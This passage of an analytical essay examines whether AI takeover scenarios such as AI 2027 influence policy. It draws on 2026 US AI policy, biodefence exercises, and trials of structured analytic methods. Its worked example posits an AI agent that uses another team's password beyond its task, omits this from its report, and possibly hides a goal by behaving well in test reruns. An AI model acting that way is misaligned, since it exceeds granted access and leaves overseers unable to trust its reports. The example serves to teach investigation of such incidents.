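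The testimony is not the only plausible influence on the bill. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace on 12 September, more than two weeks before Kokotajlo spoke, and several campaign groups wanted the same thing. *AI 2027* may have mattered mainly by making its lead author well known enough to be invited. That would be a real influence, but through his reputation rather than through readers' estimates of how likely a takeover is.

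### What the government did, and what lost attention

Promises and proposals are cheap, so the better test is what took effect. The table lists the main federal steps of 2026 after Mythos.

| Date | Step | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts export controls on two new Claude models | Binding |
| 29 September | Trump and AI company heads sign a safety accord | Voluntary |
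| 4 October | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force", with 120 days to assess risks and opportunities | Advisory at first |
| October | The Federal Trade Commission demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Legally enforceable |
| 16 October | Agencies publish ten practices for handling incidents in training and tests | Voluntary |
| By 4 December | Three bills would let the government block dangerous models | Not passed |

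The strongest step officials took came more than a year after *AI 2027*, but before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon. A demonstrated capability is the most likely trigger, though that is partly a guess. In *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four lawmakers from both parties asked the Commerce Department to explain its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria.

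After Coxon's warning, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and Trump called the safety warnings a "hoax" before he signed the accord. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the October steps, which followed both the warning and the break-ins. In early December the Super Intelligence Force gave AI developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues also describe the administration as already controlling releases in practice, so voluntary steps have become more binding. Congress, which controls federal spending, had still not passed any of the three bills.

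The states did more, with California, New York and Illinois passing laws on safety plans and incident reports for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's governor signed its law in September 2025, about six months after *AI 2027* appeared. But he had vetoed a stronger bill a year earlier, so the state was considering such rules before the scenario was published.

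If the distraction hypothesis were right, policymakers should have given immediate harms less attention in these months, but there is little sign that they did. In September 2026 California's governor signed 13 bills on children's online safety (including one on companion chatbots), seven on data centres, and one that stops employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone. The legislature had finished its session before Coxon's post, so these laws can't show whether the panic would have diverted legislators from immediate harms. They do show that a state that had already legislated on catastrophe could still legislate on chatbots and work.

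Cyberattacks also remained a priority. In a letter of 17 November published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), senators asked the Super Intelligence Force to lead a national effort against AI-assisted hacking. They mentioned unauthorised AI agents that had got into bank customers' accounts and flaws that AI had found in PHP, software that runs millions of websites.

A scandal about Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, did pull attention away in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push for tighter export controls after reports that a large customer may have helped China obtain restricted chips. By the first week of December, committees in both chambers were questioning the company's chief executive. The Democrats, who won both chambers in the November elections, have promised investigations of AI companies, data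 centres, surveillance and much else. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats also want new rules in response to the hacks by AI agents.

Overall attention to AI rose so much that several threats could get more of it at once. That fits the headline experiments of Hoes and Gilardi, in which reading about extinction did not reliably lower people's concern about immediate harms. Distraction is still possible, since a hearing about Coxon might have replaced one about loan algorithms that people wanted at the time but have since forgotten.

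### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

Unlike AI catastrophe so far, biological disasters have known outcomes. On 22 and 23 June 2001, research institutes led by the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies ran an exercise called Dark Winter at Andrews Air Force Base. Former officials played the National Security Council, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president. They watched mock television reports as smallpox spread from shopping centres in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine, which soon ran short. Within two simulated weeks there were 16,000 cases in 25 states. The organisers told the players that the disease could infect 3 million people and kill 1 million if nothing stopped it.

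The figure of 3 million cases depended on the organisers' assumption that each patient would infect ten others. The simulated attack infected about 3,000 people, and three more rounds of infection at that rate produce the total. In December 2001 the epidemiologists Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated from historical outbreaks that a patient would infect between 3.5 and 6 people. At five, three rounds give 375,000 cases, an eighth as many. A player who remembered the empty vaccine stores would have had no reason to notice how much the total depended on this assumption.

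Nunn and others testified about the exercise to Congress that summer. On 20 September, nine days after the terrorist attacks, Randall Larsen, a retired air force colonel who had helped create the exercise, briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on biological weapons. In November the government ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine, and in December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a vaccination campaign.

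| Group | Planned | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | About 500,000 | About 450,000 by late May 2003 |
| Hospital and public health workers | Up to 500,000 | Fewer than 40,000 by the end of 2003 |
| Other health workers, police and firefighters | Up to 10 million | Barely started |

The troops were under orders and the health workers were volunteers, which explains most of the difference. Many hospitals and nurses doubted that an attack was likely. The vaccine has rare but serious side effects, and at first there was no proper compensation for people it harmed. In March 2003, after several vaccinated people had heart attacks, health officials told people with heart disease not to volunteer. The government changed its ranking of the threat, but most of the people who had to carry out the policy did not change theirs.

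The timing and Cheney's briefing make it plausible that Dark Winter had some influence on this. But the government had ordered 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine in 2000, before the exercise. Each of three later events was also reason enough to worry about a biological attack: the September 2001 attacks, the anthrax letters that killed five people that autumn, and the approach of war with Iraq, which officials suspected of keeping the smallpox virus. And the exercise's designers chose smallpox because specialists already feared it, so that fear helped shape both the exercise and the policy.

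Starting from an earlier date doesn't rule out the influence of a story either. In 1998 President Bill Clinton, who had read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's novel about a biological attack on New York, asked officials how realistic it was. The novel may therefore have influenced the order of 2000.

No attack came, and investigators found no smallpox in Iraq after the invasion. That alone doesn't make the campaign a mistake, just as fire insurance can be sensible even if there is never a fire. In 2003, Samuel Bozzette and colleagues calculated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* how likely an attack had to be before vaccinating health workers would save lives overall. The threshold was about 22% for an attack on a single building and about 0.2% for a large attack on an airport. Because the threshold depends on the scenario, an official picturing the airport attack could favour vaccination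 at a probability about a hundred times lower than one picturing the building attack.

The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on the campaign, concluded in 2005 that officials had never properly explained their reasons for it. Local health departments also complained that it took staff away from other work, which is the kind of harm that comes from misranking risks. A newer smallpox vaccine that the government had developed for its stockpile did bring some unplanned benefit by helping to contain the 2022 mpox outbreak.

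### Crimson Contagion and the pandemic that followed

In 2019 the American health department ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion, which ended in August with a four-day simulation involving 12 states and many federal agencies. In the scenario, travellers returning from China brought back a new strain of influenza. The organisers estimated that it would make 110 million Americans ill, put 7.7 million in hospital and kill 586,000.

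In a draft report that October, the department described confusion over which agency was in charge, a lack of money, and shortages of protective equipment and other supplies. States disagreed about closing schools. The public learned of the report only when the *New York Times* obtained it in March 2020, after covid-19 had caused most of the same problems. The disease killed about 350,000 Americans in 2020 and more than 1.1 million by the spring of 2023.

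The Crimson Contagion scenario was right about the scale of the danger, and officials had, if anything, ranked that danger too low. The 2009 influenza pandemic had run down the national stockpile of masks, and nobody had properly refilled it in the decade since. Crimson Contagion also followed other warnings, including a pandemic scenario that members of the outgoing Obama administration presented to Trump's incoming team in January 2017.

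However, this case is weak evidence that scenarios fail to move officials. Only about five months passed between the August exercise and the first confirmed American covid-19 case, and the federal budget process takes longer than that, so even officials who accepted every finding could not have done much by January. The run-down stockpile is better evidence, because several administrations had plenty of warnings and years to fix it.

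In October 2016 the British government tested its plans for an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and found that they could not cope with a severe one. Most of the exercise's recommendations were still unfinished when covid-19 arrived more than three years later. The official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had assumed influenza, so they relied on antiviral drugs and put too little thought into how to stop a disease from spreading. The exercise correctly showed that Britain was unprepared for a severe pandemic, but because it simulated influenza, officials who had acted on every detail would still have lacked tests for a new coronavirus.

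Dark Winter and Crimson Contagion had similar simulated death tolls, 1 million and 586,000, but officials responded to them in opposite ways. Vividness can't explain the difference. Recent events are a more likely explanation, since terrorists had just killed nearly 3,000 people when Dark Winter reached the White House, while in 2019 the last pandemic had been mild. Real events also seem to have influenced officials more than scenarios on AI so far, since officials who paid little visible attention to scenarios reacted quickly to Mythos and the Hugging Face attack.

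### What a comparison would add

None of these cases has a comparison group of similar officials who never encountered the story. Suppose 30% of congressional offices that had read an AI scenario backed a safety bill after the Hugging Face attack, and 25% of offices that had not read one also backed it. If the groups were otherwise alike, the scenario raised support by five percentage points. A journalist who interviewed only the readers would find many who sincerely credited the scenario, but five in six of the readers who backed the bill would have done so anyway, assuming the scenario turned no one against it.

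The groups would probably differ, because staff who volunteer for a tabletop exercise on AI takeover are likely to worry about it already. Dark Winter has the same problem, because the people who wanted to hear about it already feared biological weapons.

People remember Crimson Contagion, like the warnings before September 2001, because the disaster happened. Exercises that officials were right to ignore left little trace, so anyone who counts the times officials should have listened to a story will miss most of the false alarms.

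A delay between the story and its effect would make cases even harder to interpret. An official might finish *AI 2027* in 2025, do nothing, and then respond to a break-in a year later with a plan from the story. A reporter would attribute the plan to the break-in. An official may also choose a policy first and then use a story to promote it, as Krishnamoorthi did with *The Matrix*.

The AI Futures Project could test some of this with its own exercises. If more congressional offices applied than it had room for, it could choose among them by lottery and compare the winners with the losers a year later. The comparison would need to cover everything the offices did, including hearings on chatbots, fraud and hiring as well as bills about AI takeover. Schiff and Schiff's experiment with state legislators measured only clicks and attendance, but bills, hearing questions and budget requests are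 public records that researchers could count for years afterwards.

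## Trials of analysis of competing hypotheses

An official who suspects that a scenario has swayed them needs a way to check. Intelligence agencies have a similar problem, because an analyst who settles early on a convincing explanation tends to interpret later evidence as supporting it. Their best-known remedy is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which rates how well each piece of evidence fits several rival explanations and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed the method and explained it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

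After the attacks of September 2001 and the intelligence failures over Iraq, a 2004 American law required intelligence analysts to use structured techniques. ACH is one of nine such techniques in the government's 2009 manual. The manual calls ACH highly effective but cites no evidence for this, as Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. Researchers have since tested ACH, and the results are mostly disappointing.

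### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out the procedure.

1. List every reasonable hypothesis, preferably in a group whose members see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one row at a time and mark whether that item fits each hypothesis.
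4. Delete evidence that doesn't help to separate the hypotheses, and reword the hypotheses if necessary.
5. Work down the columns and rank the hypotheses by the evidence against them. The one with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely.
6. Check how far the ranking depends on a few items, and what would change if those were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losers.
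8. Name future events that would change the conclusion.

Heuer explained the fourth step with a medical example. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have, because many illnesses cause a fever. The fifth step follows from his view that anyone can compile a long list of evidence that fits a reasonable hypothesis, whereas one solid contradiction may be enough to reject it.

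Heuer also told analysts to keep a hypothesis with no evidence for it until something disproves it. His example was India's nuclear tests in 1998. American agencies had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. Heuer thought ACH would have made them consider that India was preparing a test and hiding it, in which case the lack of signs would have meant very little.

### A worked example: the borrowed password

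ACH is best suited to explaining events that have already happened, such as an AI agent's use of credentials outside its task. In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to repair a broken sales report by morning. The agent finds the payments team's password in a shared folder and uses it to get the missing figures from a locked database.

There are three hypotheses. The instruction may have been so vague that the agent had no reason to think the password was off limits. Training may have rewarded the agent for finishing tasks at any cost. Or the agent may have a hidden goal, such as collecting access for later use, and the report gave it an opportunity. The investigators mark each item of evidence with a plus if it fits a hypothesis, a minus if it doesn't and a zero if it is neutral.

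| Evidence | Vague instruction | Reward for finishing | Concealed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repaired the report | + | + | + |
| It opened a notice reserving the password for the payments team, then used the password | − | + | + |
| Its summary for the manager left out the password | − | + | + |
| In ten reruns with an explicit ban on other teams' passwords, it never used one | + | − | + |
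| It read only the table it needed | + | + | 0 |
| Number of minuses | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The investigators delete the first row because it fits every hypothesis. The concealed-goal hypothesis then ranks first, with no evidence against it. An agent determined to finish its task by any means should have broken the ban at least once, but an agent with something to hide would behave well while people were watching. Successful hiding fits almost any evidence, so evidence rarely counts against this hypothesis.

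In the sixth step, the investigators find that the only minus for the reward hypothesis depends on the reruns. If the agent could tell the reruns were tests, that minus disappears and the two hypotheses tie. For the eighth step, the investigators might watch for the agent using a password it doesn't need for any task, which would point to a concealed goal.

Suppose the company has traced many earlier incidents and knows what caused them. A Bayesian analysis starts with how common each cause is, then multiplies that by the probability of seeing each item of evidence if that cause is the right one.

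| | Vague instruction | Reward for finishing | Concealed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier incidents | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Chance of using the password despite the notice | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of leaving it out of the summary | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of obeying the ban in all ten reruns | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of reading only the table it needed | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Product | 2.9% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
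| Probability given the evidence | 35% | 59% | 6% |

Each value in the last row is one product divided by the sum of all three. The calculation assumes that, for any given cause, the items of evidence are independent of each other.

The evidence favours the concealed goal here too, raising its probability from 2% to 6%, but the reward hypothesis is still about ten times as likely because the concealed goal started so low. If the three causes had been equally common, the probabilities would have been 59% for the concealed goal, 30% for the reward and 11% for the vague instruction, the same order as in the matrix. The two methods disagree only because ACH has no step for base rates, meaning how common each cause is to begin with. With the other two causes in the same proportion to each other, the concealed goal would come first only if it had caused more than about one in six earlier incidents.

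Heuer's second step allows assumptions as evidence, so an analyst could add a row for the rarity of concealed goals, but one more minus would only tie the concealed goal with the reward hypothesis. In reality, nobody has a reliable record of how often concealed goals cause incidents, so the 2% would be a guess. But a Bayesian has to write the guess down, where colleagues can dispute it. An analyst who takes the answer straight from the matrix treats the three causes as equally common, probably without noticing.

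The methods also treat supporting evidence differently. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, four items fit one hypothesis very well and one strongly contradicts it. A second hypothesis has almost no evidence for or against it, apart from one item that mildly contradicts it. ACH ranks the second hypothesis higher because it ignores the four items that support the first.

Heuer called the count of minuses only a rough ranking and warned, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He also let analysts write probabilities in the cells instead of signs. An analyst who does that and adds base rates is doing Bayesian analysis.

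### Fifty British analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. The researchers randomly chose half to learn the method in a half-day session and then use it. The other half could work however they liked and had the training after the experiment.

Each analyst judged which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the region's people. They also knew how common 12 features, such as having a job or being under 40, were in each tribe, and which of these the man had. By Bayes' theorem, the correct probabilities were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

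The four estimates should have added up to 100%. They added up to 154% in the untrained group and 177% in the ACH group, an inflation that support theory predicts. The average estimate was 21 percentage points from the correct figure in the untrained group and 26 points in the ACH group. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. With only 25 people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from ACH reducing the average error by two points to ACH increasing it by 11.

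Both groups did badly. The analysts did better than chance, since random numbers would have been off by 33 points on average. But someone who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe a 25% probability would have been off by only 13.5 points.

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written work of the same 50 people. The paper is therefore not a second trial, but it shows what the analysts did with the method.

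| Number of analysts who | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the evidence separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Picked the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

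The ACH group was better at several things that Heuer wanted analysts to do. It also judged the usefulness of each item of evidence more accurately, with a correlation of 0.68 between its ratings and an objective measure, against 0.17 in the untrained group. This did not lead to better answers. Untrained analysts who rated the evidence well also tended to make more accurate estimates, but the two skills were almost unrelated in the ACH group. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the matrix helps people compare hypotheses on one item at a time but gives them a poor rule for adding up the columns.

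Many analysts did not follow that rule. Only five of the 25 in the ACH group ranked the tribes purely by the evidence against them, while 19 also counted the evidence in favour. Nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. The trial arguably tested a half-day course rather than ACH itself, but an agency that adopts ACH would also rely on analysts who learned it on a course. Dhami and colleagues mention an earlier study in which army intelligence officers resisted using the method even after training and repeated instructions.

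The untrained analysts were instructed to consider all four tribes and explain why they had rejected the alternatives, and 16 of the 25 drew a matrix without being asked. Both groups knew the rival hypotheses from the start. The trial compared ACH with a lighter version of the same idea, so it can't show whether listing rival hypotheses is better than considering only one.

### Correcting and averaging the estimates

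Mandel and colleagues had more success when they corrected the analysts' estimates afterwards. One method, coherentisation, changes a set of estimates as little as possible so that they are consistent with the laws of probability. If an analyst gives four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and taking five points off each brings it to 100%. This correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each estimate by the total instead reduced it to 13.

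The researchers then averaged the corrected estimates of all 50 analysts, which reduced the error to 9 points, 61% lower than at the start. Averaging three people's estimates gave most of the benefit.

Part of this gain was an accident of the task, because averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. Random answers average about 25% for each tribe, which happened to be fairly close to the truth. But averaging the analysts' estimates also put the tribes in a more accurate order, and averaging random numbers did not. The analysts evidently had some relevant knowledge, though it was hard to see in any one person's answers.

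An official could correct estimates about AI in the same way. Suppose the official gives a 30% chance to an AI takeover, 40% to a seizure of power by a few people, and 70% to neither. These add up to 140%, and dividing by the total gives 21%, 29% and 50%. All three shrink by the same factor, so the correction can't fix a wrong order among them. It could change how takeover ranks against an engineered pandemic, because the pandemic estimate is not part of the set and stays the same.

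The correction also needs a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes. It would have removed the excess probability in Tetlock's scenario exercises, but it can't correct a single estimate from an official who has read one scenario.

Averaging estimates can correct a wrong ranking if people make different mistakes. If everyone in a department has read *AI 2027* and it has pushed all their estimates in the same direction, the average will be off in that direction too.

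Recalibration uses a forecaster's record to adjust new forecasts. In 2014 Mandel and Barnes found that intelligence analysts' forecasts were too cautious, and that moving them closer to 0% or 100% removed much of the error. The same adjustment would lower a 5% estimate of AI takeover. But it works only if the new forecasts resemble the old ones, and analysts' records contain nothing like a takeover.

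American agencies have also tried a classified prediction market, in which analysts trade on their forecasts. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that the market was substantially more accurate than conventional analysis of the same questions, though Mandel argued the next year that it was too soon to tell. A market can't reward correct forecasts of human extinction, so it could only help with the earlier steps of a scenario.

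### Messier evidence and the case for ACH

Defenders of ACH object that real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages, and that the method is meant to rank hypotheses, not give probabilities. Mandel and colleagues also checked the rankings. The average correlation between the analysts' order and the correct one was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without, a difference that could easily be chance. They also see no reason why a method that fails on a tidy problem should work on a messy one. That isn't quite convincing, because a matrix might be more useful to someone with hundreds of documents, the situation for which the American manual recommends ACH, than to someone with 12 facts on a page.

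Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used messier evidence, though not more of it. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to decide in six cases whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check that used words such as "likely", plus two informants with ratings such as "fairly reliable". Before seeing the cases, all participants gave a probability for each phrase, so the researchers could calculate what each person's own numbers implied.

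In one example, a participant takes "likely" to mean 75% and assumes that a weak informant is right 55% of the time and an excellent one 95%. The background check and the weak informant both suggest that the suspect is a street artist, which puts the probability of that at 79%. The excellent informant then says the suspect is in a gang, which lowers it to 16%.

ACH did not bring people closer to the answers their own numbers implied. On average, participants agreed with those answers about which hypothesis was more likely in 65% of cases, and the method made no significant difference. Their estimates were also far too close to 50%. The ACH group was slightly less consistent, though the difference just missed statistical significance. Its estimates for two cases that were identical except for swapped labels differed by 22 points on average, against 18 for the others. ACH users also gave weight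 to worthless evidence. They counted a claim they thought had only a 50% chance of being true about 30% as much as one they were sure of.

Other trials have given similar results. According to Karvetski and Mandel, Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrives. They also report that in their own experiment with Irwin, people's estimates were less coherent after using ACH than before. Participants treated two clues that always occurred together as separate pieces of evidence. An official assessing AI risks could make the same mistake by giving a break-in and a senator's letter about it separate rows in the matrix. Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case, and those trained in ACH rated the suspect's guilt about the same as those who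 had only read about cognitive bias.

A few results favour ACH. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes a January 2000 paper in which Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found a significant advantage for ACH. In 2008 Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in people with no experience of analysis, but not in experienced analysts, who already had less of it. The study had only 24 participants, so the result may not be reliable. If it is, ACH might do more for a legislator's staff than for the intelligence analysts who learn it. Karvetski and Mandel similarly suggest that ACH may help the worst analysts but hold back the best, though nobody has tested this.

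Heuer's layout may be part of the trouble. In an experiment with 161 students and staff at a British university, most people who saw the matrix on its side, with the hypotheses in rows, considered the evidence against a hypothesis. Most of those who saw Heuer's layout or plain text relied only on the evidence in favour. The same researchers found that about two-thirds of 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets weighed the evidence on both sides and 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, so the bias Heuer wanted to cure may be less common among analysts than he thought.

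In *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), John Wilcox and David Mandel reviewed six experiments and concluded that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, though parts of it might help. They advised agencies not to require analysts to learn or use it. Mandel had helped run several of the experiments on ACH, so the review is not fully independent. But Whitesmith and Maegherman's team, who worked separately from him, also found no benefit.

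The strongest remaining argument for ACH is that it leaves a record. Heuer said that colleagues who disagree can use the matrix to find the cell where they differ. The trials mostly tested people working alone, so they provide little evidence about this use. In one of the few group experiments, from 2008, all nine groups of students used ACH, so there were no groups without it for comparison. Confirmation bias was stronger in groups whose members agreed from the start, which supports Heuer's advice to bring together people with different views.

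### Using ACH on a scenario

Heuer meant ACH to work for forecasts as well as explanations. In his sample matrix, he considers whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Retaliation is a single decision that a government makes fairly soon, and preparations for it may already be visible, whereas *AI 2027* describes a chain of events over several years. Its two endings share every prediction that anyone has graded so far, so an official who used them as rival hypotheses would have to delete those rows at step four because they don't help distinguish between the endings.

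ACH is meant to compare hypotheses that can't both be true. It works badly for comparing a path with its outcome, because the path is a special case of the outcome. If the hypothesis is the exact path in *AI 2027*, every missed detail is a minus, including China's failure to merge its AI companies by mid-2026. If the hypothesis is that AI takes over by some route, hardly anything that happened in 2026 could count against it. The vague version would easily rank higher. That order is right, since a path can't be more probable than its outcome, but ACH would reach it for a bad reason, because a vague claim that AI will never be dangerous would also collect very few minuses.

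Even a perfect matrix would only show which hypothesis is most likely. An official ranking takeover against an engineered pandemic also needs to know how much harm each would do.

ACH is better suited to the smaller questions on which a scenario depends, such as why an agent used somebody else's password, but its faults matter there too. An official who trusted the matrix in the invented case would conclude that the agent probably had a concealed goal, and might then worry much more about takeover. The Bayesian answer of 6% justifies more concern than the original 2%, but far less than the matrix suggests.

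For an official considering a scenario, the most useful part of ACH is the first step, naming alternatives to it. The trials didn't test this step properly because the researchers supplied the hypotheses, so the evidence comes from other studies. Doctors in Redelmeier and colleagues' study thought a diagnosis less likely when the list named more alternatives. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Williams and Mandel, in which people's estimates were more accurate and coherent when the question spelled out the opposite possibility. They also cite a 1984 experiment in which people were less inclined to dismiss unwelcome evidence after imagining how they would react if it pointed the other way.

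Before estimating the probability of the race ending of *AI 2027*, an official could list other ways the next ten years might go. AI research might speed up while people stay in control, a war or a market crash might hold it back, or progress might slow for technical reasons. The list also needs an entry for everything else. The official would then give the race ending and each alternative probabilities that add up to 100%.

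Each rival story also needs about as much detail as the original. That is a lot of work, and an official who already believes the original will probably write weak rivals. Someone who doubts it, such as a devil's advocate or a red team, would be a better choice for the job.

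## Red-team review and other ways to check a scenario

A red team is a group assigned to find faults in someone else's plan or estimate. Psychologists have mostly tested a simpler version, the devil's advocate, who argues against a group's view without necessarily believing the objections. Either could help an official who has read a persuasive story about AI. The official could also read several contrasting stories, have one group write the stories and another estimate their likelihood, or write a policy into a story to see where the policy fails.

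### Red teams in government

Some red teams play the enemy. In an interview with Lawfare in August 2026, Kokotajlo described a war game that the Japanese navy held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The officer playing the Americans kept his fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the real Americans would not know the Japanese were coming. The Americans did know, and they won the battle in much the same way.

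Other red teams produce a rival estimate. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* describes how, after American intelligence failed to foresee Egypt and Syria's attack on Israel, CIA director William Colby proposed a formal way of challenging analysts' conclusions. The proposal never got past discussion. In 1976, however, a panel of outsiders known as Team B studied the CIA's secret evidence on Soviet forces and wrote its own assessment. Its members already thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, and their assessment reached the same conclusion. They expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but there were about 235. When they found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, they suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret.

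After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA set up the Red Cell, a small unit that writes deliberately unconventional analyses. Officials also form red teams for single decisions. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, CIA analysts were at least 90% sure that he was in the house they were watching, while the most doubtful member of a red team put the chance at 40%. He was there, but one case can't show which estimate was better, since an event with a 40% chance happens quite often.

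Team B raised an estimate and the bin Laden team lowered one, so the choice of reviewers matters a lot. A panel of people who have feared AI takeover for years would be a poor check on *AI 2027*, and so would a panel of AI company lobbyists, who would be inclined to dismiss it.

Governments know little about how well such reviews work. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that the agencies strongly promote structured methods but have done little to check whether the methods improve analysis.

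### Assigned critics and sincere ones

In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments on devil's advocacy. According to the summary in De Dreu and Weingart (2003), people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. Many experiments in this field measured accuracy. Schweiger and Finger (1984) note that much of the research used one kind of laboratory task, in which people learn to predict a number from several clues. Researchers can score each prediction because they know the right answer. But Schweiger and Finger also found signs that the order in which people received the material affected the results, and they doubted that earlier studies had tested the method properly.

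Experiments with groups point the same way. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past studies favoured both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry over unchallenged expert advice. In dialectical inquiry, a second plan starts from opposite assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared the two methods in 25 groups doing a complicated planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions but took longer. Every group used one method or the other, so the experiment can't show how either compares with ordinary discussion.

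*Uncovering hidden profiles* compares teams that had a devil's advocate with teams that held an ordinary discussion. In a hidden-profile task, each member of a team has different facts, and the team can find the best option only by combining them. The teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal friction, which the researchers thought might make a decision harder to carry out. The researchers also warned that the gain might shrink when the best option is harder to find.

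De Dreu and Weingart add that the benefits of disagreement disappear quickly as conflict gets more intense. Across the studies they combined, teams that argued more about their work tended to perform worse, with a correlation of about −0.23. That doesn't prove that arguing made teams perform worse, because teams that are already failing have more to argue about.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that a critic who is only playing a part does much good. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments behind this view. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case, and every argument they saw from others was scripted. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two others also favoured a low sum, while a third either agreed or argued for a high one. Some participants believed that the dissenter was sincere,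 while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the dissenter's arguments were the same in both cases. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted them, separating original thoughts from repeated ones.

People who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their initial view. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then tested whether it mattered what people knew about the critic's real opinion. The devil's advocate held the assigned view in one version and the opposite view in another, and in a third nobody knew the advocate's real view. Sincere dissent beat all three. The study measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, which is closer to creativity than to accuracy.

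In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. She also thinks a majority draws its power from unanimity, so one sincere dissenter frees others to think for themselves, even if the dissenter is wrong. If she is right, a minister who tells an aide to attack *AI 2027* may come away more convinced by it, and would do better to talk to someone who really thinks the story is nonsense.

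### The premortem

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method so that people could voice doubts without seeming disloyal. It also avoids the problem Nemeth identified, because members write down reasons they actually find plausible.

Klein wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 that imagining an event as having already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He cited a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, which mainly found that people give more reasons for an event when they take it as certain than when they think it only might happen. The paper did not score whether those reasons were correct.

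In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem on 178 students, who evaluated a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Nobody knew how well the plan would have worked, so the study can't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

A premortem could also worsen the problem it is meant to solve. Carroll's students thought a candidate more likely to win after imagining the victory, so an official who imagines that an AI safety policy has ended in takeover may come to think takeover more likely. Someone who suspects that *AI 2027* has already swayed them could reverse the exercise by imagining that it is 2040 and no takeover has happened, then writing down what prevented it. That might make them overestimate the chance of a good outcome, but it would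 push against the scenario's influence.

### Vitalik Buterin's review of AI 2027

In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a sincere critique of *AI 2027*. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepted for the sake of argument that superhuman AI would arrive on the story's schedule, though he expected it to take longer. He disputed the assumption that the leading AI would gain enormous powers while everybody else's defences stayed roughly where they are now. The scenario's infographic has cancer and ageing cured by 2029, so he thought it odd that people would still be helpless against a virus in 2030.

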